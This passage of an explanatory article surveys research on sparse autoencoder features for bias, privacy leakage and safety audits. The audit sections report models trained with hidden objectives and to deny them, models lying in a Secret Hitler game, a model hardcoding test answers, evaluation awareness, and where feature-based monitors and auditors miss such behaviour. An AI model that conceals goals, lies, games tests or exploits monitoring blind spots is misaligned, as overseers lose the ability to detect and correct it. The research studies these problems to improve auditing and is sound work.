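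| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 |

All five gaps were statistically significant. On pain medication, the 2B model slightly favoured Black patients and the 9B model slightly favoured white ones.

This time, Ahsan and Wallace ablated every race-related feature they could find, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. This had no effect on the gap in three of the five tasks, and reduced it by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. Ablating features in five layers instead of one made little difference to the model's answers.

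The contrast between the two tasks is clearest for fibroids. When the 9B model invented patients with fibroids, ablating one feature reduced the share who were Black from 99% to 73%. On real notes, ablating that feature and eight others left about 90% of the racial gap. Success on the simpler task of inventing patients would therefore have been poor evidence that the model had stopped using race on the harder task with real notes.

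The ablated features probably did activate on race, because every edited note stated it explicitly. Information about race may also have been in other features, or in parts of the activations that the SAE didn't reconstruct. Earlier layers may also have copied it to other tokens, where different features represented it. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is more mixed with clinical concepts in these tasks. If so, removing it could also remove information that the model needs for a diagnosis.

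Ahsan and Wallace also report that ablation changed the overall difference between the "yes" and "no" scores by at most 2.9%. This is a less useful measure of bias than the racial gap between patients, because an intervention could close a small gap completely while barely changing the average score.

An instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better on these tasks, reducing the gap in four of the five. For cocaine abuse, however, it overcorrected and made the model much more likely to answer "yes" for white patients. Instructions, too, may work on one task but not on another.

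Hu and colleagues found a similar difference between stated race and indirect clues. They studied neurons instead of SAE features in three models, using sentences that mentioned only a patient's language or country. Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the effect of neurons associated with explicit racial terms eliminated each model's most common error, while reversing the effect of neurons associated with languages and countries left some of those errors.

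The results could overstate how well the intervention removes bias. Hu and colleagues chose neurons from the last four layers by how strongly they favour race-related words, so reversing the "Asian" neurons may simply stop the model from writing "Asian". They applied the intervention to cases the model had got wrong, so the results don't show how it affects correct answers. The intervention also might not change a diagnosis, where the answer doesn't contain a racial term.

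Anthropic's earlier study *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. Raising the steering factor of a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13% on a standard test, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire in text about age. More general features for neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories of the test. The label on a demographic feature is therefore a poor guide to how the feature will affect bias.

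The choice of test matters even for methods that don't use SAEs. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), by Karvonen and Marks, models that seemed fair in simple tests of hiring decisions showed race and gender biases of up to 12% when the prompt included realistic details such as a company's culture or a limit on how many candidates to select.

### When no race feature appears

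A model can represent race even when an SAE search finds no feature for it. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary study, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to the chat version of Gemma 3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of applicants with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with white-associated names.

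They then averaged the difference between the activations for the two groups and added this vector to the model's activations on applications it had approved from people with white-associated names. In layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the vector turned almost every approval into a denial. Steering in the opposite direction changed few decisions. Qwen2.5 14B showed the reverse asymmetry, and steering Llama 3.1 8B didn't reliably change its decisions.

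This intervention was so strong that it provides limited evidence about ordinary decisions. The vector was about 1% as large as the activations, so multiplying it by 40 added a change about 40% as large as the activations. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used vectors for the differences between names associated with the same race, and these changed far fewer decisions. But those vectors were much shorter, so the same multiplier produced a smaller change in the activations. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would make the comparison fairer.

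Tripathy and Buckmann also searched SAEs with about 16,000 features in four layers. They ranked the features by how much their activations varied with the race associated with the name, after accounting for details such as income and credit score. None of the top features was recognisably related to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model spreads this information over many features or that the SAEs were too small to have a separate feature for it.

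A narrow race feature could produce the same result. Ahsan and Wallace's feature fires on the words "African American", but it might not fire on a name. Tripathy and Buckmann could also have missed a feature that fires only on the name itself if they read the SAEs at the final token, as they did in their other measurements.

Prompting, like steering, could make the model use the names. Another language model searched for instructions that would bias the decisions without directly asking for racial discrimination. One of its prompts told the model to judge applicants' "social credibility", partly from their names. With that prompt, the model approved 37.6% of applicants with white-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names.

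## Personal-data features: memorised content or a recognised format

A feature that fires on an e-mail address may be responding only to the format, such as an @ sign followed by a domain name. It may instead indicate that the person appeared in the training data, without encoding any details about them. Or it may encode one memorised record, such as the link between a particular name and its address.

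An analyst who mistakes a format feature for a memorised record may report that the model had memorised an address that a user has just typed, because the feature fires on it. If ablating the feature stops the model from writing an address, the analyst may also think the address has been removed, although it is still in the model's weights.

### Testing with invented addresses

Invented addresses and people can help separate the three readings, because they predict different results:

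| Test | Format | Familiarity | One record |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented address | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Other people's memorised addresses | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| The person's name alone | Silent | Fires | May fire |
| Ablation | The model struggles to write any address, even one in the prompt | The model recalls less about many people | The model fails to recall only this address |

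The invented addresses should look like the real ones, for example by using the same company's domain. It would also help to compare the model with a copy that never trained on the records.

A feature for a single private record would be surprising in most SAEs. By the rule of thumb from work on Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE with 65,536 features has an even chance of learning a record that occurs about 15,000 times per billion tokens of training text. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that SAEs are organised around the most common short token sequences. A feature for one exact string is therefore more likely to reflect boilerplate, such as an e-mail footer, than private information.

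Language models can memorise even rare text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied how Pythia models memorise both duplicated and rare sequences. A model could therefore have memorised an address for which its SAE has no feature.

### PrivacyScalpel and the Enron e-mails

In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from leaking memorised e-mail addresses. They finetuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B on e-mails from the US energy company Enron, then put 3,300 names into four prompt templates such as "The email address of [NAME] is". A response counted as a leak if it gave the correct address. Gemma leaked addresses on 5.15% of the 13,200 prompts, or about 680.

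Their method has four steps:

1. They train a probe on each layer to tell passages with an e-mail address from passages without one, using text from the Pile. In Gemma, layer 9 did best, with an accuracy of 94.7%.
2. They train a TopK SAE on that layer, with 65,536 features and 512 active per token.
3. They take 1,538 Enron passages that contain addresses and rank the features by how strongly they fire from the start of the address onwards.
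4. While the model writes, they set the top-ranked features to zero at the latest token.

For comparison, they ablated entries of the activation vector directly, without an SAE. They also measured average accuracy on three sets of questions about science and everyday knowledge. The results for Gemma were:

| Units ablated | Leakage (SAE) | Accuracy (SAE) | Leakage (no SAE) | Accuracy (no SAE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
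| 0 | 5.15% | 58.52% | 5.15% | 58.77% |
| 100 | 3.72% | 58.54% | 4.58% | 58.10% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 58.25% | 2.83% | 58.07% |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 58.05% | 0.01% | 55.40% |

Ablating 1,000 features nearly eliminated the leaks and barely reduced accuracy. Steering also worked. One version added a vector to the active features to push them away from the pattern for text with addresses. At its strongest setting, it reduced leakage to zero, with accuracy at 58.19%.

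Frikha and colleagues conclude that SAE features give a better trade-off between leakage and accuracy than single neurons, but the advantage was smaller in Llama 2 7B. Ablating 1,000 features there cut leakage from 2.92% to 0.10%. Ablating 1,000 entries without the SAE cut it from 3.11% to 0.21% and reduced accuracy somewhat more. With only 50 units ablated, leakage was lower without the SAE.

Comparing equal numbers of features and activation entries is also lopsided, because in Gemma 2,000 is about 3% of the SAE's features but about 87% of the activation vector's entries. Removing most of the vector lowered accuracy by only about three points, which suggests that these questions are a weak test of damage, perhaps because the intervention affects only the latest token.

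### Fifteen passages were enough

The results count against the idea that each feature carries one record. Features that Frikha and colleagues chose using some people's addresses also suppressed the addresses of other people, which they had held out for the test. Ablating 1,000 features still cut leakage to 0.05% when they chose the features using only 1% of the passages, or about 15. Fifteen passages are enough to find features for the format of an address, but too few to find features for thousands of separate records.

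The probes also suggest that the layer could be found from the format of email addresses alone, since recognising an @ sign doesn't require any memory of whose address it is. After the model's first layer, a probe was already 92.9% accurate at identifying passages that contained an address, less than two points below the best layer.

Some of the 1,000 features may have little to do with addresses. The ranking uses only passages that contain addresses, so a feature that fires strongly on nearly all text would also rank highly. Comparing these passages with similar ones that have no addresses would have removed many such features.

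The results therefore fit best with features that recognise the format of an e-mail address, but they don't rule out features that respond to familiar people. The finetuned models had seen the Enron addresses, and such features could also help them recall many different addresses. Checking whether the chosen features activate on invented Enron addresses would help to settle this. Another useful test would be to have the model copy an address from its prompt or write an ordinary e-mail. If it couldn't, the intervention would have suppressed e-mail addresses in general.

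### Random features also suppress recall

A drop in leakage is weak evidence about what a feature represents, because a single wrong token is enough to stop a model from reproducing an exact string. When Frikha and colleagues replaced Gemma's activations in layer 20 with an SAE's reconstruction, leakage fell to 3.27% without any ablation. In layer 9, reconstruction alone made no difference, so it can't explain their main result, but they didn't ablate random features for comparison.

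Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with randomly chosen features. They asked it for the opening lines of 40 well-known books and measured how much of each opening it reproduced. In 100 runs, they picked a feature from one of three layers, each with about 131,000 features, and varied the steering strength. Strong steering sharply reduced recall in all three layers, and they couldn't find any specific feature responsible for the drop.

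Strong steering often damaged the model's writing, but in the last of the three layers, scores on reasoning and general knowledge questions stayed close to normal. Steering features that nobody chose for their connection to the memorised text can therefore produce the same pattern as in PrivacyScalpel, low recall with good accuracy elsewhere. The two interventions differ too much to conclude that random features would have worked on the Enron addresses, but the result shows why the control is needed.

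A recall score can also hide a leak. When Suri and colleagues steered against a feature labelled as rhyming words and asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model invented most of the passage but placed Mr Dursley at number four, Privet Drive. If he were a real person, the response would have revealed his home address.

Two later studies of memorisation also don't identify an SAE feature that carries a single person's record. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reduces verbatim copying with one direction that detects it and another that steers against it, both derived from activations and gradients rather than an SAE. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses an SAE on models that score chatbot responses, but its 32 features describe kinds of training examples, such as opinionated answers on political topics, rather than individual ones.

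### Yellow Submarine and Turquoise Submarine

The evidence for familiarity features is much better. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They used Gemma Scope SAEs to find features that separate the two groups at the last token of the entity's name.

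For each feature, they calculated a separation score:

$$s = f_{known} - f_{unknown}$$

Here $f_{known}$ and $f_{unknown}$ are the shares of known and unknown entities on which the feature fires. For features that fire on unknown entities, the order is reversed. They scored each feature separately on the four entity types and ranked features by their lowest score, so a feature that worked only for films would rank poorly. They also excluded features that fire on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile.

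The best "known" feature in the 2B model fires on "Michael Jordan", *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the best "unknown" feature fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The paired names have almost the same format and differ only in familiarity, as in the test with invented addresses. The unknown features also fired more often, and the known features less often, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, although some of the titles may have appeared earlier.

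These features show that SAE features are not always narrow. Contrastive selection often picks features that fail on new data, but Ferrando and colleagues required theirs to work on four types of entity. They searched every layer for the most general feature, so their result does not show that broad features are common. In the early layers, even the best features were more specialised.

Steering experiments support the label. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the unknown feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. They compared these results with those from steering with ten random features, a kind of control that PrivacyScalpel lacks. The steering was strong, at about twice the length of the activation vector,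 and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They also found a likely mechanism. When the model answers a question about a known entity, some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy facts from the entity's name to the place where the answer will appear. Steering with the unknown feature made these heads attend less to the name.

An e-mail address is also a fact about a named person, so a familiarity feature might affect whether a model leaks the address without containing any part of it. The separation scores in Gemma 2 2B peaked around layer 9, where Frikha and colleagues intervened. Some of the features they ablated could therefore have been familiarity features, but nobody has checked. Ferrando and colleagues tested only public entities, so we also don't know whether the familiarity features they found respond to private individuals.

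Another of their features shows that a label based on ordinary text can be too narrow. The feature is from Gemma 2B, an older chat model, and its top-activating examples on Neuronpedia include text about a fire whose cause is still under investigation and a patient whose condition is undisclosed. An analyst might label it "undisclosed information in news reports", but it also helps predict whether the model is about to give a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.73.

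### Profanity copied from the prompt

Gao and colleagues found features for profanity and child sexual content in GPT-2 Small by looking for features that made particular next words more likely. Holding the profanity feature at negative values greatly reduced profanity, but the model sometimes still copied it from the prompt. They don't report how often this happened. An analyst who tested only prompts without profanity could have concluded that the feature controls all of it. Similarly, an intervention against leaked addresses needs to be tested on prompts that contain addresses, because a model might stop recalling an address but still repeat one that a user has pasted in.

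### Finding personal data in users' messages

A system that removes personal data from messages needs features for format and context rather than for memorised records, because it has to detect names and addresses that were not in the model's training data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes such a system, which the interpretability company built with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, for messages to Rakuten's AI agents.

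The detector runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE with 32,768 features. A classifier then uses the features to mark each token as part of a name, postal address, phone number or e-mail address, or none of these. Goodfire trained the classifier on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' data, and tested it on real ones. It reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same language model to do the task.

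The classifier also kept more of its recall on real messages than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. A smaller model finetuned for the task did equally well when a prediction had to match a name or address exactly, and better when covering half of it was enough. On English-only synthetic text, the SAE had no advantage over the activations. The companies that built the detector reported these figures, and outsiders can't check them because Rakuten's data is private.

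The classifier learned from synthetic messages, so its success on real ones suggests that SAE features can represent personal data without memorising particular people. As with the toxic-comment classifiers, we can infer little from this about any single feature. Goodfire describes the features the classifier uses as very interpretable but doesn't report its interpretability results. Its SAE was narrower, relative to the model, than most in earlier studies, and Goodfire expects wider SAEs to split features more and generalise worse when there is little training data.

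### What feature pages reveal

Publishing the texts behind a feature's label can create a privacy risk. Sites such as Neuronpedia show each feature's top-activating examples, so a page for a phone number feature could become a list of phone numbers. For one feature, Gao and colleagues print examples that include lines from chat logs with what appear to be users' names.

Much of this text comes from the public web, so a feature page mainly makes it easier to find. The risk would be greater for features labelled from private records, such as the discharge summaries in the study of patients' race. No one seems to have directly measured how often feature pages expose personal data.

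Removing the text may not protect privacy if researchers still publish the activations. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) tested attacks on embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) of clinical notes. When the embeddings were unprotected, the attacks recovered the patient's sex 88% of the time, diseases 70% and symptoms 83%. SAE activations might reveal more or less than these ordinary embeddings.

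A list of active features could reveal information about the input, even without the activation values. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) tested attacks that tried to rebuild images from sparse activations in which 95% of the values were zero. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the reconstructions scored 0.435 with the full activations, 0.428 with only the positions of the active units, and about 0.14 with random positions. The experiment didn't use SAEs or text, but it is a reason to test what an attacker could recover before publishing which features fire on a private record.

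## Safety audits: a planted objective and features labelled "deception"

A safety audit looks for behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend or that the model conceals. Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model conceals, so it is hard to tell whether an audit has missed something. Researchers therefore train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask auditors who don't know about it to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025, and three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded during training.

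A team can't repeat an auditing game once it knows the answer, so one game can't show which tools help in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with a language model that can repeat an audit many times, and gave it SAE features as one of its tools.

### Forty thousand invented documents

They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or expressing scepticism about AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved this way. These documents only described the behaviour, but the models still adopted it when told they were PRISM-4.

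The models often confessed when asked directly, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them not to confess. Of the two methods they used, the one that explicitly penalised confessions worked better. The combinations of behaviour, planting method and secrecy training gave 56 models in total.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and at the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

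The SAE tool used Goodfire's SAE for the original Llama 3.3 70B, with its existing labels. It recorded the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 general questions. A language model then removed features whose labels described syntax or other low-level patterns, and after that discarded any token whose remaining features had no common theme. This filtering made the output short enough to read, but it could discard a single informative feature that fired among unrelated ones. It also depended on the labels being right.

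SAE features gave little benefit overall, however the model had been trained. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools, which didn't use the model's internals, had a helper model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

### One audit in 16, then eight

SAE features did help with one of the models that opposed AI regulation. The model showed this behaviour only when a conversation turned to specific legislation, so an auditor who never raised the subject would see nothing unusual. The results for the version trained on documents, with the weaker secrecy training, were:

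| Tool | Successful audits out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a model that describes another model's activations in words) | 14 |
| Writing the start of the model's replies, with a helper model | 15 |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model | 15 |

The SAE tool returned features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The auditor then asked about AI policy until the model revealed its bias. Narrow features were useful here because they pointed the auditor to a specific subject. A broad feature for politics would have left far more questions to try. The features also didn't need high recall, since a few activations were enough to suggest the subject, and the auditor could test that guess by questioning the model.

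The improvement from one success to eight is probably not just luck, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur in less than 1% of single comparisons. But Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from 56 models, and it was also one of the 12 models they used to develop the tools, including the filter for common themes.

Another check would be to run the original Llama on the same questions, since some features about AI governance might fire whenever someone asks an AI system about its goals. Subtracting the original model's features would leave those that the planted behaviour had added or strengthened.

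A relevant feature didn't always lead the auditor to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. For this model, the tool returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The feature's label was close to the right subject but didn't indicate the cheating, and the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding without checking for hardcoded answers.

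### Searching the training data instead

An auditor with access to the training data would hardly have needed the SAE. The 40,000 documents describe the behaviour openly and are about PRISM-4, so a search for that name should have found them. SAE features are more useful when the data is private, is too large to search without knowing what to look for, or doesn't state the behaviour in words.

Even without the data, an auditor could get the model to reproduce something like it. When the auditor had the model continue raw text, with no chat format, 86.6% of audits succeeded on models trained on documents with the weaker secrecy training, and 82.6% on those with the stronger. The method probably works because the task resembles how these models learned the behaviour. It worked much less well on models trained on conversations.

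Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while a problem that develops gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Their main results come from one base model and one auditor, and a more capable auditor might have made better use of the programming feature.

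### The word "smile"

A feature for a single word can be what an auditor needs if the secret is a word. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. When the word was "smile", feature 9936 of a Gemma Scope SAE fired strongly on several tokens of the model's hints, although "smile" didn't appear in them. This feature therefore responds to more than the written word, unlike many of the features that separate reasoning from web text.

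The method picks the features with the highest average activation and uses a table to convert them to words. It can therefore find a secret only if the table has a feature for it. The SAE has only about 16,000 features, so many words would have no matching feature.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, extended this test to two other kinds of secret: an encoded instruction in the prompt and the user's gender. To choose which SAE features to show an auditor, they gave each feature *f* a score:

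$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ is how often it fires in general. If two features have the same average activation, one that fires on one token in 100,000 scores five times as high as one that fires on one in ten. The score is designed to favour narrow features, because a feature that fires on most text is little help in identifying a particular model's planted objective.

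The auditor, a smaller language model, guessed more secrets correctly when it had the SAE's feature descriptions, but the best methods again did not use the model's internals. One of them wrote the beginning of a confession and let the model finish it. The auditor also had a large hint in every case. When the secret was the user's gender, the auditor was told that the model had learned the user's gender and only had to choose between two answers. In a real audit, without that hint, it might not ask about gender at all.

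### Lying in a game

An auditor looking for deception already has a concept in mind, so the obvious approach is to search an SAE's labels for "deception" and watch those features. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players hide which side they are on.

The model receives a transcript of five completed rounds and the start of a sixth. It plays the Fascist Leader and wins if the others elect it president. Two players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them and the new president can pardon offenders.

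All 38 models in the study lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so comparisons between models are unreliable. The prompt told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", which makes lying much less surprising. DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that their results therefore can't show that models would lie spontaneously.

They then examined Gemma 2 features whose labels mention deception. Four of these, labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts", did not activate in most examples of lying. Only feature 5665, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. An analyst who relied on the other four would have missed most of the lies.

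DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how often each feature fired, so it isn't clear how many cases these features would have missed. An appendix describes the features for betrayal and political falsehoods as "consistently flagged", which seems to contradict the main text unless the phrase refers to the keyword search that found them. The result is plausible, but it gives no usable estimate of the features' recall.

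### Text about deception

A feature can accurately detect text about deception and still be silent when a model deceives someone. The two overlap only partly:

| | Mentions deception | Doesn't mention deception |
|---|---|---|
| The model is lying | "I would never deceive you. I am a Liberal." | "I am a Liberal", written by the Fascist Leader |
| The model isn't lying | A summary of a fraud trial | "I am a Liberal", written by a real Liberal |

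A feature for the subject of deception fires on the left-hand column, but monitoring requires one that fires on the top row. The two statements in the right-hand column use the same words, so a feature can distinguish them only if it responds to the conflict between the statement and the role assigned earlier. If an SAE is trained mostly on web text, its training data may include many articles about liars but few cases in which the model itself contradicted what it had been told.

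The top-activating examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would contain stories of betrayal and reports of fraud, which all fit the label "deception". For a similar reason, the researchers who found features for lying in Claude 3 Sonnet warned against reading much into them.

The game could also cause false alarms. Its full prompt describes "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections", so a feature for deception might activate on the prompt even if the model then told the truth. A fair test would keep the prompt and answer almost the same, change only the model's role, and record the features on the answer alone. This would show whether the features activate on the lie and stay inactive when the claim is true.

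Another explanation is that the model treats the claim as a legitimate move in a game. People who bluff at poker aren't usually called liars, and a feature for fraud might reasonably not activate on a bluff. DeLeeuw and colleagues partly addressed this with examples from an earlier study in which a simulated stock trader hides insider trading from its manager. The same features were mostly inactive on these too, but the researchers looked at only a few selected examples.

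### Turning the features down

DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features from Goodfire's SAE, in a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of Liberals and Fascists. Turning down any single feature with a deception label didn't stop the model from lying. For comparison, turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

The appendix describes some exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented lying, but made the text much less coherent. A feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. A search for deception labels would have missed the most surprising exception, a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", which produced guilty confessions at its maximum setting.

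These exceptions fit poorly with the paper's broad conclusion that deception features give no control over lying. But the paper doesn't report how many times each edit worked, and the model already lied in at least 90% of ordinary trials, so any increase would have been hard to detect. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that features for lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them disrupts both.

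Choosing features by their effects avoids relying on their labels. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a later layer's output instead of rebuilding their input. The prompts involved a secret key, and an answer counted as non-deceptive if the model revealed the key. A feature counted as a deception feature if changing its activation to six times or minus four times its original value switched the answer's category. 112 features met this criterion.

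A model that openly refuses to share a key isn't deceiving anyone, so some of the 112 features may represent secrecy or refusal rather than deception. Such strong steering could also change an answer just by disrupting the model. The control groups came from the same 112 features, so they can't show how often unrelated features would have passed.

### Many features together

In the same study of lying games, DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more positive result with unlabelled features. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to Llama and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade. In plots of the SAE activations, the responses where it traded were clearly separated from those where it refused. They take this as a sign that SAEs can help detect violations even when the feature labels don't help.

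The features with the largest differences are labelled "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order contains a quantity and a trade instruction, while a refusal usually doesn't, so most of these features may just detect an order form. They would presumably also fire on a legal trade. The categories also don't measure lying, since a model can make an illegal trade and report it honestly. Comparing legal and illegal orders in the same format would be a better test.

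Stronger evidence comes from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), which trained a classifier on 1,598 features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". On separate examples from the same dataset, the classifier caught most lies while wrongly flagging as few as 0.1% of honest responses. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to wrongly flag over 10% of honest responses. If one response in 1,000 is a lie, the classifier would raise about one false alarm per lie at the lower rate and at least 100 at the higher rate.

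Deception-labelled features can therefore, as a group, contain a lot of information about lying, even if each one misses most cases. As with the toxic-comment classifiers, this doesn't validate the labels. A classifier trained on 1,598 random features would show whether selecting by label helped.

SAE features may not add much to lie detection either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on ordinary activations, using only one layer of Gemma 2 27B, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE probes were generally equal or slightly worse at detecting several kinds of lie. They improved some results in a setting where deception overlapped with other safety concerns, perhaps because separating the concepts helps there.

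### SAE features in system cards

Developers now use SAE features in the system cards they publish with new models. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence each other) as practical tools it tried in its alignment assessment.

*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on a version of the model already partly trained as an assistant, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Using this version should reduce the risk that labels fit the base model but not the assistant. The features have labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

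Anthropic identified causally important features with gradient attribution. This method estimates how much an output would change if a feature's activation changed slightly, so it can separate features that influence an answer from those that are merely active. But it doesn't test whether a feature's label is accurate. A feature labelled "guilt and shame" could strongly affect a risky action yet respond only to the wording of apologies. It would then be a mistake to report that the model felt guilty, or even that it represented its action as wrong. Testing the feature on apologies for trivial things and on wrongdoing described without emotion would help to rule out this kind of mislabelling.

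System cards also examine evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model recognises that it is being tested. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) reports that Anthropic looked for signs of this in the model's activations, even when the model didn't mention it, and tested the effect of suppressing them. If a model behaves worse when these signs are suppressed, its good behaviour may have depended on knowing it was being tested.

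If suppressing a feature doesn't change the model's behaviour, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose a feature labelled "this is a test" responds only to exam-style questions. Suppressing it in a simulated office would have no effect, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model behaves well whether or not it recognises a test. To avoid this mistake, the auditor would need to know how often the feature fires when the model recognises that kind of test, and whether other features carry the same information.

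### Concepts the auditor didn't think of

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones, which explains part of this pattern. They divide tasks by whether the concept is an input, as in detecting deception, or an output, as in finding a hidden behaviour. For tasks where the concept is an input, they point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier trained directly on the activations starts with an advantage.

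They also think narrow features are useful for discovery. In one of their examples, a model writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" is active before the model starts the second line, which suggests that the model has planned the rhyme. A feature that fired on all animals couldn't have shown this.

The deception results mostly agree with this view. Single features labelled "deception" were poor detectors and gave little control over lying, and large groups of features offered no clear advantage over ordinary activations. The audit of the model that opposed AI regulation also fits. The SAE's features led the auditor to a subject that the auditor had rarely thought to try, and the auditor then confirmed the behaviour without relying on the features.

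However, the other audits count against the claim that SAEs are especially powerful for discovery. Peng and colleagues argue that simple alternatives are less able to list unknown concepts, but in AuditBench a helper model that wrote many varied prompts was better at this than the SAE. Low recall also matters in discovery, because a misleading feature wastes a few of the auditor's questions, whereas the auditor may never investigate a behaviour that activates no recognisable feature.

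Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important, and much of safety monitoring involves known concepts, since developers already know they want to detect lying. But neither prompting nor SAE features had solved the hardest audits, in which models were trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. On these models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.
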